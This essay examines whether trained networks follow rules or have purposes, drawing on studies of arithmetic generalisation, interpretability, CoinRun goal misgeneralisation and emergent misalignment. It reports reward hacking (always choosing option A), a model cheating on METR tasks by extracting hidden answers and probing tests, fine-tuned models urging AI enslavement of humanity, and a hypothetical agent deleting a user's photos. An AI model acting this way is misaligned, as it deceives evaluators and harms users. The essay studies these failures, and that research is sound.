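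To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes on its activations, as in the Othello study. The best probe identified what was in each square with about 70% accuracy. Its estimates of the positions of the model and the goal were less than two squares out on average, even in the largest mazes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze that the probe reconstructed. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

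The evidence for this is limited. Overall, 82.5% of the model's moves were right for the reconstructed maze and about 87% for the real one, so the reconstruction predicted the model's moves slightly less well. The reconstruction did better when the researchers counted a move as right if it suited any of several likely positions for the model and the goal, but that also makes a move more likely to count as right by chance.

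Another probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves. After the model had reasoned about the maze but before it moved, the probe predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its best accuracy on the first five moves in order was only 7.3%, but random guessing would achieve about 0.1%. This suggests that the model's activations contained a rough plan.

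In the Othello study, altering the activations that recorded the board changed the model's moves to fit the altered board. Here, in preliminary experiments, altering a single layer at points like those the probes had read had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer, either where the model processed the map or just before it answered. Altering every layer where the model processes the map is close to giving it a different map. The probes found information about the goal, but the experiments didn't show that the model used that information to choose its moves.

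The useless key is difficult for all of these accounts. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association conflicted with the goal in the prompt. On a behavioural measure, a detour to the key counts as a failure to pursue the goal square. Someone taking the intentional stance could predict the model better by saying that it also likes keys. Hubinger's test would require evidence that the model was searching for routes that included the key. For Butlin, the detour would be an action with a goal of its own if the model had learned to collect keys because doing so led to later rewards, but it would be the continuation of a familiar pattern if the model had only been trained on text about games in which players collect keys.

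## How could one tell whether a trained network follows a rule or only coincides with it?

A language model that picks up useless keys in a maze may have the goal of collecting keys, or may be continuing a pattern from text about games. This kind of ambiguity is easier to study in arithmetic, where nobody disputes the right answers. Suppose a network has correctly answered every sum anyone has given it. We can ask what would make it true that the network follows the rule of addition rather than just coinciding with it, and what evidence would show that it does.

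Kripke's sceptic let the woman know every fact about herself, so his question was about truth rather than evidence. People who test networks know much less, but unlike psychologists, they can read every weight, run the same network on as many inputs as they like, and change its activations to see what happens. They still need some view of what following a rule is to tell which findings matter.

According to *Machines of Meaning* (2024), rules are models of the consistencies in behaviour, not its source, and the norms of language come from its social function. On this view, any consistent behaviour fits some rule, and a network's answer is wrong only by the standards of the people who use the network. Studying the network's internals could then explain its answers but not show which rule it was supposed to follow. Internal evidence matters more on Millikan's account, on which conforming to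 a rule is a system's purpose only if doing so explains how the mechanism behind the behaviour survived.

### Sums that are longer than the training examples

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) compare a language model's training data to the woman's past sums. They argue that a finite record of right answers can't establish that a model has acquired a rule, and that testing it on a few unfamiliar cases only makes the record longer. They propose extending the cases step by step and checking whether the model still applies the rule.

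In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned six small models, ranging from roughly 125 million to 7 billion weights, on 50,000 sums each. They then tested the models on longer numbers, counting an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | Correct 1–2 digits beyond | Correct 3–4 digits beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
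| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Only three of these six models are near ceiling up to the trained length, although Barman and colleagues describe their models that way. All six reached at least 97.7% accuracy when the researchers added special ways of representing numbers. These aids also raised accuracy to between 27% and 73% on numbers one or two digits longer. On numbers three or four digits longer, no model with these aids got more than 10.4% right.

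Lucie-7B got 98.6% of sums right within its trained range, but only 13.6% right when the numbers were one or two digits longer. If each digit had carried a small, equal risk of error, it should still have got about 97% of the longer sums right, so random slips can't explain the fall. Something must go wrong specifically when the numbers exceed the trained length.

Part of the difficulty may be working out which digits belong together. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-0.6B with labels showing each digit's column. The labels included no instructions for adding or carrying, yet accuracy at three or four digits beyond the trained length rose from zero to 34.2%.

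### Ten larger and smaller models

Barman and colleagues also tested ten ready-made models without training them further on sums. They used three Llama models from Meta, four Qwen models from Alibaba, two SmolLM2 models and one OLMo model, ranging from 135 million to 70 billion weights. The tests used 214 pairs of word problems, and the two problems in each pair had the same structure but different stories. In the first problem of one pair, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the second, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 and 53 for different purposes, and sells the rest for $17 each. A model had to write a formula for the first problem, (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*, then use its own formula to get the second answer, 205 × 17 = 3,485.

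Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B got 91.6% and 90.2% of the second problems right when asked to solve them directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when using their own formulas. When the largest number in each problem had 13 digits, these scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote more than 85% of the formulas correctly.

Much of this difficulty seems to come from the arithmetic rather than from using a formula. When the researchers gave Qwen3-32B the same large quantities, already matched to their variables, and asked for the answer directly, it scored 45.3%, about the same as it did with its formula.

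In another test, the researchers gave models a procedure for addition and asked them to write down every step. The models had to add the last digits and any carry, write down the resulting digit, remove the last digit from each number, and repeat. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to zero.

Even correct answers didn't show that Qwen3-32B had used the procedure. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct steps. When asked to add 55,900 and 40,560, it wrote a 0 at every step and ended with a line that implied an answer of 100,000, but then gave the correct answer, 96,460. It had conformed to the rule "give the sum" while breaking the more specific rule it had been asked to apply.

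These results are little evidence about the best systems of 2026, because Barman and colleagues tested none of them. The largest model they used, Llama-3.1-70B, came out in 2024, and they switched off the extended reasoning that Qwen3 models can do before answering. They acknowledge that tools or training on intermediate steps might let models handle longer sums.

### What failure and success can show

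Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had acquired the rule of addition would extend it to longer numbers, or at least get worse gradually. They say that models instead collapse "as the plus/quus problem predicts". But the plus/quus problem doesn't predict a collapse. The sceptic would be just as doubtful about a network that could add million-digit numbers, because there would always be longer ones. The collapse is useful as ordinary evidence that the network's method depends on the length of the numbers, but it doesn't show which rule the network was supposed to follow.

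Millikan's hoverfly example shows that a system can be supposed to do something it isn't always disposed to do. If all the hoverflies had a blind spot for certain speeds, they would still be supposed to turn when a female's image moved at one of those speeds. Similarly, a network trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits may fail on 21-digit numbers. Training moved its weights towards giving the sum, and we don't need an exception for longer numbers to explain why its answers lowered the loss. If training gives networks purposes at all, this one is plausibly supposed to add 21-digit numbers too, and it is making a mistake when it fails. As with the hoverfly, this assumes that addition is a more natural rule than addition with an exception.

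A network may fail at a task it has the competence to do, just as someone whose hands are too cold to sharpen a drill bit may still know how. Perhaps the network can add but fails on numbers of unfamiliar length because it can't line up the digits. The experiment with column labels makes this more plausible but doesn't establish it, because the researchers trained a separate copy with the labels, and that copy may have learned something the original never did.

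Neither success nor failure on a test proves whether a network follows a rule. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a man called Kevin who reliably separates Ming vases from forgeries. He may have seen these vases before and memorised their labels, or he may be sorting them by condition, which works only because the forgeries in this batch happen to be shabby. Either way, his perfect score is no evidence that he can detect forgeries.

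BERT, an earlier language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that a few simple tricks could largely explain its scores, such as saying that a conclusion followed if it shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples designed to make these tricks fail.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as "a regularity in model behavior" across similar test conditions. On that definition, Kevin can detect forgeries as long as he meets only shabby ones. Harding and Sharadin want a definition that excludes such coincidences. They propose that a model can do something if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as aimed at doing it. They call producing such output "trying", but don't claim that the model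 has a will or intentions. The background conditions include the wording of the question, so a model may have a capability that a badly worded question doesn't reveal.

One proposed test of whether an output is directed at a task is to change the input in two ways. The output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only the wording does. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", it should answer 58 when 24 replaces 23, and still answer 57 when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". Suppose instead that the instruction is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model again answers 57, which is correct, but it would presumably give the same answer for 24 + 34, which would show that it wasn't adding.

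This test catches many coincidences, but not all. A network that computed quus would pass it on 23 + 34, because plus and quus agree on all the numbers involved. The difference would show only with a number of 57 or more, so the tester has to think of trying one. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour can't settle every case and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

Harding and Sharadin's method also doesn't count some failures, because it discards any output that isn't directed at the task. If a network's answers to very long sums stayed the same when someone changed the digits, those answers wouldn't count against its ability to add. Harding and Sharadin therefore warn against broad claims about a model that "tries" only on a narrow range of questions.

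A capability in this sense also differs from a purpose. A model may be able to write hate speech even though nobody wanted it to and nothing in its training rewarded it. Conversely, a blind hoverfly has the purpose of catching females but can't do it.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Because single neurons in such models usually do several unrelated things, the researchers built a substitute for the model that is easier to interpret. It is made of "features" that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They traced which features influenced which others on a given input, then checked these findings by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

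When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes at once. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds only the exact last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activating a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

Earlier studies had found related methods. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network trained to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock face with 113 hours. The network represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation. Its task had only 12,769 possible questions, so the network never had to extend a rule to ever larger numbers. Barman and colleagues cite later studies suggesting that language models also represent numbers partly by their remainders, such as the remainder after dividing by 10, which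 is the last digit. They also cite Nikankin and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm.

The two routes in Claude don't support that conclusion, because an unfamiliar method can still be a method of adding. Carrying digits and combining an estimate with a last digit are different ways of conforming to the same distal rule, which is to give the sum, just as houseflies and hoverflies catch females in different ways.

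The method gives the right answers because an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum, together with the correct last digit, always identifies the sum. A normal explanation should be like this, showing why the answers are right and covering many pairs of numbers at once. A table that stored the answers to all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 would give the same outputs, but no such explanation would apply to it.

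This method wouldn't be enough to add two 20-digit numbers, because an estimate within 5 of the sum would already be almost the whole answer. A model would need some other way to find the middle digits. Lindsey and colleagues didn't trace sums that long, but a mechanism like this could explain why a network adds short numbers by a sound method and still fails on long ones.

A normal explanation also has to be about past successes, whereas the tracing shows how the finished model works. To connect the two, researchers could disable the mechanism in copies of the model saved during training and check whether the loss rose on the text the model was learning from.

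The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is active in many texts that contain no explicit sum. In one, the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature also helps with tables of costs and astronomical measurements. It probably lasted because adding helped the model predict figures in all these kinds of text, whereas a memorised list of school exercises would not have helped with them.

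Such evidence can count against particular alternatives to addition. A network that computed quus could have all the same features for small numbers, but it would need an extra part that detected a number of 57 or more and made the answer 5. Researchers who searched for this part and didn't find it would have a reason to reject quus. They couldn't reject every rule with an exception in this way, because a network can fail on some inputs without having an extra part that causes the failure.

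Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the schoolbook method, not the one they had found. They explain that the model learned to describe calculations from people's descriptions, but learned to calculate by a different process. Its account is therefore poor evidence of its method. The same is true of the steps Qwen3-32B wrote down, which didn't lead to the correct sum it then gave.

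Written reasoning can still be informative. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that after models have mastered a test, transcripts of their work still contain signs of how capable they are, and that in some domains these signs were in the models' reasoning and use of tools. But reasoning that shows how capable a model is may not accurately describe how the model got its answer.

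Evidence from inside the network is also limited. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the inputs they have tried, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does.

### Rules that have not diverged yet

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argued in 2025 that no amount of evidence could justify claiming that a language model has learned an aligned function, meaning one that does what people want. For any aligned function that fits everything a model has done so far, infinitely many misaligned ones fit too. A model may have learned to be helpful, or to be helpful until a certain date and harmful afterwards. Arvan concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment. In his January 2025 Scientific American article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he wrote that safety testing can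 at best create an illusion that the problem is solved.

The existence of infinitely many rival functions doesn't by itself make "be helpful" improbable. Someone could give "be helpful" a probability of 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 among infinitely many rivals, as 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on. If there is a rival for every moment at which the model might change, the 0.1 can be spread over all those moments. The figure of 0.9 may be wrong, but we can't find the right one by counting functions. There are also infinitely many harmless variations, such as being helpful until a certain date and then being helpful in a slightly more formal style.

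The more basic claim, that finite evidence always fits more than one function, is true of everything, not only of trained networks. A colleague who has been honest for 20 years has also conformed to the rule "be honest until next March". If that makes it unjustified to trust a language model, it also makes it unjustified to trust the colleague, or to expect bread to be nourishing tomorrow.

Arvan may accept part of this comparison. Best of AI's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a summary of his article, reports that he thinks adequate alignment may require measures like those societies use with people, such as policing and social practices. But the evidence that policing works is also finite, so if his argument defeats safety testing, it defeats this remedy too.

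He would have a stronger case if he said that we know less about language models than about people. Humans are what Millikan calls a real kind, so experience of some humans is evidence about others. A new model may differ from earlier ones in ways that nobody has had time to discover. Some misaligned rules are also serious possibilities because training could easily have produced them. "Go to the green lamp" was such a rule for the robot, and moving the lamp was enough to distinguish it from "go to the charger". By contrast, nothing in the robot's training would explain why it had learned the rule "go to the charger until next March".

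Finite tests can support claims about unseen cases if we assume something about how those cases relate to the tested ones. If a network gets more than 1% of a certain kind of sum wrong, its chance of passing 500 random tests of that kind is less than 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Passing them all is therefore good evidence that its error rate on such sums is 1% or lower. But if the tests used numbers of up to 20 digits, this calculation doesn't apply to longer ones. When Barman and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on numbers of up to 20 digits without any special aids, it got every sum with 21 or 22 digits wrong.

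*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) applies similar reasoning to alignment, examining how many partial measures of what people want a system must learn from before it does well on others it hasn't encountered. Its guarantees depend on assumptions that connect the two sets of measures. Arvan is right that the evidence alone can't supply these assumptions, but it doesn't follow that all assumptions are equally good.

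He also takes later misbehaviour to reveal which function a model had already learned. That follows if what a model has learned is determined by everything it will ever do. On Millikan's account, a model that became harmful next March might instead be failing to do what, given its history, it was supposed to do. The harm would be the same either way, so anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know its dispositions as well as its purposes.

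## If training produces an unintended goal, is the system supposed to pursue it?

Researchers have trained a real system that fails in much the same way as the imaginary robot that drives past its charger to a green lamp. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. They trained the network on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Touching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

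When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in new circumstances competently pursues an outcome other than the one rewarded in training. An agent that had lost its skill would have got stuck or died on the way.

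The coin had some effect on the agent, which collected slightly more coins than a player who couldn't see them would run into by accident. The simplified robot likewise still responded a little to its charger. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent could learn to find coins anywhere if its training coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of the level.

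To test whether the original agent was heading for the end wall rather than simply going right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going. Its training had also used a critic, a second component that predicts how much reward is still to come. The critic's predictions were highest when the character stood beside the wall, and a coin on the screen made no discernible difference to them. The two components had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

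Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. They estimate how likely it is that a path was produced by something seeking a goal, rather than by a simple device that reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. They tested this on paths they had constructed on a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of a goal-seeker was 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for one that mostly wandered at random. A path to the correct goal also scored 0.9999, so the method can show that behaviour is aimed at something, but not what it is supposed to be aimed at.

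### A language model that always answers A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, tested language models with a similar setup. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and used reinforcement learning to fine-tune models on 1,266 of them. The right answer was always option A. Rewards for correctness therefore went only to correct answers, but a model could earn them either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

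They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the right answers in random positions. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the answers right. Without the biased training, it chose A 26% of the time and got 82% right. The larger Qwen2.5 models, however, mostly went on solving the problems.

Some of the models that chose A could still do the maths. In one example, a Qwen2.5-3B model correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, then chose option A, which was $3. A second language model, acting as a judge, found that Qwen2.5-3B reached the right answer in its reasoning but then chose a wrong one in 66% of cases. A stricter check, which looked only at the last number in the reasoning, found this in 19% of cases.

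"Goal" may be too strong a word for choosing A, which takes one step and no planning. The CoinRun agent has a better claim to a goal. Jumping over a pit earned it no immediate reward and helped only by letting it get further, and Butlin's account of goals requires this kind of history.

### Three standards

We can judge these systems by what people wanted from them, what training rewarded, or the goals they acquired. The chatbot whose raters preferred answers they agreed with is a useful comparison.

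| System | What people wanted | What earned the reward | What the system acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Reaching the coin | Touching the coin | Going right |
| Multiple-choice model | Solving the problem | Giving the letter of the right answer | Choosing A |
| Chatbot marked by raters | Accurate answers | High marks | Agreeing with users |

What people want from a system determines its deployment functions, and different people may want different things. Langosco and colleagues placed the coins where they did to see whether the agent would go wrong, so an agent that skipped the coin was, in that sense, what they hoped to find. It failed only by the standard of someone who wanted it to play CoinRun well.

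In CoinRun, the reward matched what such a person would want, because the agent received it for touching the coin. The chatbot's reward did not, because raters gave high marks to agreeable answers that were wrong. Langosco and colleagues use this difference to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a badly chosen reward. A system with a badly chosen reward can score highly while doing something nobody wants, whereas the CoinRun agent scored poorly on the same reward it was trained with.

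If we judge the agent by the tendency it acquired to go right, it succeeds when it reaches the right-hand end and fails when it falls into a pit. Researchers can measure this kind of success. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores agents on a suspected substitute goal that was never used in training, to check that they pursue it competently and aren't just playing badly. But if the agent is only disposed to go right, falling into a pit is no more a failure than salt not dissolving. Going right is a standard for the agent only if it is one of the agent's purposes.

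### Did going right help to explain the reward?

The rat that avoids soap has a real purpose, even if soap never harmed it, whereas the hoverfly that darts after anything of the right apparent size is only disposed to do so. Millikan described both animals some 30 years before Langosco and colleagues ran their experiment, and they don't ask which one their agent resembles. The argument here therefore extends her account. It also assumes that training can create purposes.

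The argument for treating going right as a mere disposition is that the program rewarded the agent for touching coins. Had the coin been in the middle of a training level, an agent that jumped over it and ran to the end would have earned nothing. Going right without touching a coin never earned the agent a point, just as chasing pebbles never helped a hoverfly to reproduce.

But the agent's history differs from the hoverflies'. Male hoverflies did chase pebbles, but we can explain how they reproduced without mentioning that. In training, the coin was always there when the agent got to the end, and the agent got there by going right, so any explanation of how it reached its coins has to mention that it went right.

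The agent is better compared to the male hoverfly, who is supposed to follow a certain formula when he turns because following it led his ancestors to females. The agent is supposed to go right because going right led it to coins. If the coin is in the middle of the level, the agent still goes right, as it is supposed to, but skipping the coin is not part of its purpose, just as chasing a pebble is not part of the hoverfly's. Like the rat, the agent fulfils one purpose but fails at the further one that the first was meant to serve.

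The reward may explain less than this suggests, however. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an idealised system that picks at random among several fixed policies, or ways of behaving. Training changes only how probable each policy is. In their model, one training step of size 1 multiplies each probability by

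*e*^(*p* × (*r* − *m*))

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here *p* is the policy's current probability, *r* is its average reward, and *m* is the average reward of the whole mixture.

Suppose that a CoinRun agent starts with a 30% chance of going right, a 10% chance of heading for the coin and a 60% chance of wandering. While the coin is at the right-hand end, going right and heading for the coin each earn 1, and wandering earns 0, so *m* is 0.4. After one training step, the probabilities are about 38%, 11% and 50%. Going right was 3 times as probable as heading for the coin and is now about 3.4 times as probable, although both earn the same. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in general, among policies that earn the highest reward, those that start out more probable pull further ahead.

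A real network may well have similar head starts, even though it doesn't consist of three fixed policies. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a substitute goal can be easier to learn because it relies on simpler features, or because the agent makes progress towards it more often. If so, the reward explains why the agent doesn't wander about, and the head start explains why it goes right instead of heading for the coin. The agent's history then gives it the purpose of going right as a way of getting coins, but not at the expense of coins, because no training level made it choose between going right and getting the coin.

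Neander's reasoning about the frog leads to a different conclusion. The network hardly responded to coins, so training can't have favoured any part of it for responding to them. On her view, the parts that steer the character have the function of responding to whatever they do respond to, such as the layout of the level, and they work properly even when the character runs past a coin. But her claim was about what a sensory signal represents. It may be right about the network's parts while the agent as a whole still fails to do what earned it points.

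It is harder to say whether the agent is supposed to run through the permeable wall. Every training level ended when the agent touched the coin, so it had never been rewarded for running further. "Go right" is a simpler rule than "go right as far as the wall", and Millikan leaves out exceptions that explain nothing. But if the purpose of going right was to reach a coin beside the wall, there was a good reason to stop there.

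None of this means that the agent morally ought to do what it is supposed to do. A landmine is supposed to explode when someone steps on it, but it would be much better if it didn't. Even if flattering people is one of a chatbot's purposes, that gives its developer no reason to let it continue.

### Behaviour that training never scored

Training can also change behaviour that it never scores. The case that such behaviour has a purpose is much weaker than the case for going right, which led to points.

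Mishra and colleagues asked their models to choose between a career killing people for money and one doing honest work. A Qwen2.5-1.5B model trained on the biased maths questions chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when it was option A, but never when it was option B. The test used only one question, but swapping the options clearly shows that the model chose killing only because it was option A.

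Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately produced a by-product of training in a small model, Gemma 3 1B. They first taught it to answer half the time as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and half the time as "Bob", who does the opposite. Apart from the labels, the questions were the same. They then used reinforcement learning to reward only correct answers to A questions. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. Nothing in the second stage rewarded refusing B questions. The refusals came with Alice, as a thumping sound comes with a pumping heart. However, the first stage had deliberately taught the model to refuse them as Alice, so a by-product of one stage of training may have been the target of another.

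Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a surprising by-product of training in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (2026), the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

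The fine-tuning compared the model's code with sample code and never scored its opinions about humanity. A model that wrote the same code and gave decent answers to everything else would have scored just as well. So on a historical account, the hostile answers seem to have no purpose.

However, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in a control experiment where the training examples presented the insecure code as educational. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to produce it. The original examples may have taught the model a general rule, such as "harm the user", that leads to both the bad code and the bad advice. The bad advice might then have a derived purpose, as the rat's avoidance of soap does.

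This would follow only if the general rule explained the model's success better than the narrow rule "write insecure code". The exception in "be harmful when writing code and harmless otherwise" may make that rule look more complex than "be harmful", but it helps to explain the models' earlier success, because they had already been trained to give acceptable answers to ordinary questions. If we count their whole training history, a model that recommends enslaving humanity is failing at a purpose its earlier training gave it. This conclusion is tentative because, according to Nature Asia's English summary (2026), it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

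### Means that nobody specified

A system may also do something nobody asked for because it helps the system do what it was asked to do. Researchers call the aims behind such behaviour instrumental goals, and they worry most about systems acquiring resources, gaining power and avoiding being switched off. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) uses Aristotle's philosophy to explain how such goals arise.

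Aristotle distinguished natural things from artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, but a wooden bed is for sleeping on only because people made it for that purpose. Fourie regards AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from the people who design, train and deploy them. Once someone has set an end, it may have requirements that nobody chose. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity, as when building a house requires bricks and beams. In Fourie's example, people train a system to plan far ahead and then use it where resources are scarce, so acquiring resources can become necessary even though no designer specified it.

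Other unplanned behaviour comes from coincidence. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to market and happens to meet someone who repays him a debt. A training method, a user's request and a fault in a computer network may also combine to produce something that nobody aimed at. Fourie concludes that people can't remove every instrumental goal as they would a bug, so they should expect such goals and manage them, for instance by shortening the period over which systems plan.

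Hypothetical necessity is about what a system must do to succeed, and the system may not do it. A house needs bricks even if the builder has forgotten to order any. "Necessary" is also often too strong. More money would help with almost any project, but people complete most projects without first raising more.

The usefulness of a means also does not settle whether a system is supposed to use it. For example, a company might use a model that was rewarded in training for repairing software on a computer with a full disk. To make room for its tests, the model deletes an employee's photographs, which it has never done before. If training rewarded a general ability to find whatever means a repair required, the deletion might have a derived purpose, as a chameleon's new skin pattern does. The deletion is still a failure by the company's standard, because the company wanted a repair that left other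 people's files alone, even if nobody wrote that down.

An agent can also keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes with keys and locked chests, where opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed what it was already carrying. Hypothetical necessity explains why the agent needed keys during training, but we have to look at its history to explain why it later collected keys it didn't need.

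### Eleven hours or 270

The choice of standard can also change a measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

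METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimated time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, but the interval is much wider, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remain for several of the long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement of what the model can do.

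The model's actions were the same in all three calculations. Copying a hidden answer is a failure by the standard of what METR wanted, but a success by the standard of what the scoring program accepted. Leaving the attempt out resembles Harding and Sharadin's proposal to ignore any output that isn't directed at the task.

Each choice suits a different question. Someone who wants to give the model legitimate work needs to know how often it will do the work as asked. Someone worried about break-ins may care more about what it can achieve by any method. Counting every attempt to cheat as a failure may underestimate the model's ability to solve the tasks honestly, because it may have cheated on tasks it could have solved.

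It is less clear what the model itself was supposed to do. If its training rewarded passing tests by any means, cheating may be one of its purposes, as going right was for the CoinRun agent, but cheating may be a by-product if training rewarded only honest solutions. The evaluation doesn't show which is the case, and METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

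### If we only want to prevent harm

Someone responsible for safety might find this question irrelevant. A robot that knocks people over is equally dangerous whether knocking them over is its purpose, a by-product of its training or a failure to do something else. To predict harm, we need to know a system's dispositions, meaning what it will do in given circumstances. If we had a complete list of them, also knowing its purposes would not improve our predictions.

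This is correct, but nobody has such a list. We have some test results and, often, a record of how the system was trained. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined how much we can learn from such a record. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained some of them to find a different object. Afterwards, they put two objects in each maze, including some with new colours or shapes, and recorded which one each agent reached first.

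The agents' choices were quite consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted its preference in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even for features that the second object didn't have. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its training sequence alone, and they report that it was accurate even for kinds of sequence they had not used to develop it.

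The record isn't enough without some knowledge of what a network learns most easily. Brown and Young's agents tended to rely more on shape than on colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem, which matched the original target in colour but not in shape.

Training history can also help predict how behaviour will change. Mishra and colleagues took the models that had learned to choose A and gave them 200 more steps of training on maths questions with shuffled answers. Many recovered on maths, though unevenly. Some still chose A far too often on other subjects, which the new training didn't cover. Two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B models chose it for about 84% of questions in a short test of subjects such as biology and logic. Someone who knew only that a model had recovered on maths would have missed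 the remaining bias towards A.

A critic can accept all this evidence and still deny that the system has a purpose. The predictions rely on what happened in training, and "this behaviour led to reward" is a causal claim, so the critic is right that prediction doesn't require saying what the system is supposed to do. But engineers also have to decide which outcomes count as errors and how to respond to them. If they treated each skipped coin as clumsy play, they might train the CoinRun agent for longer on the same levels, which could just make it faster at running past coins.
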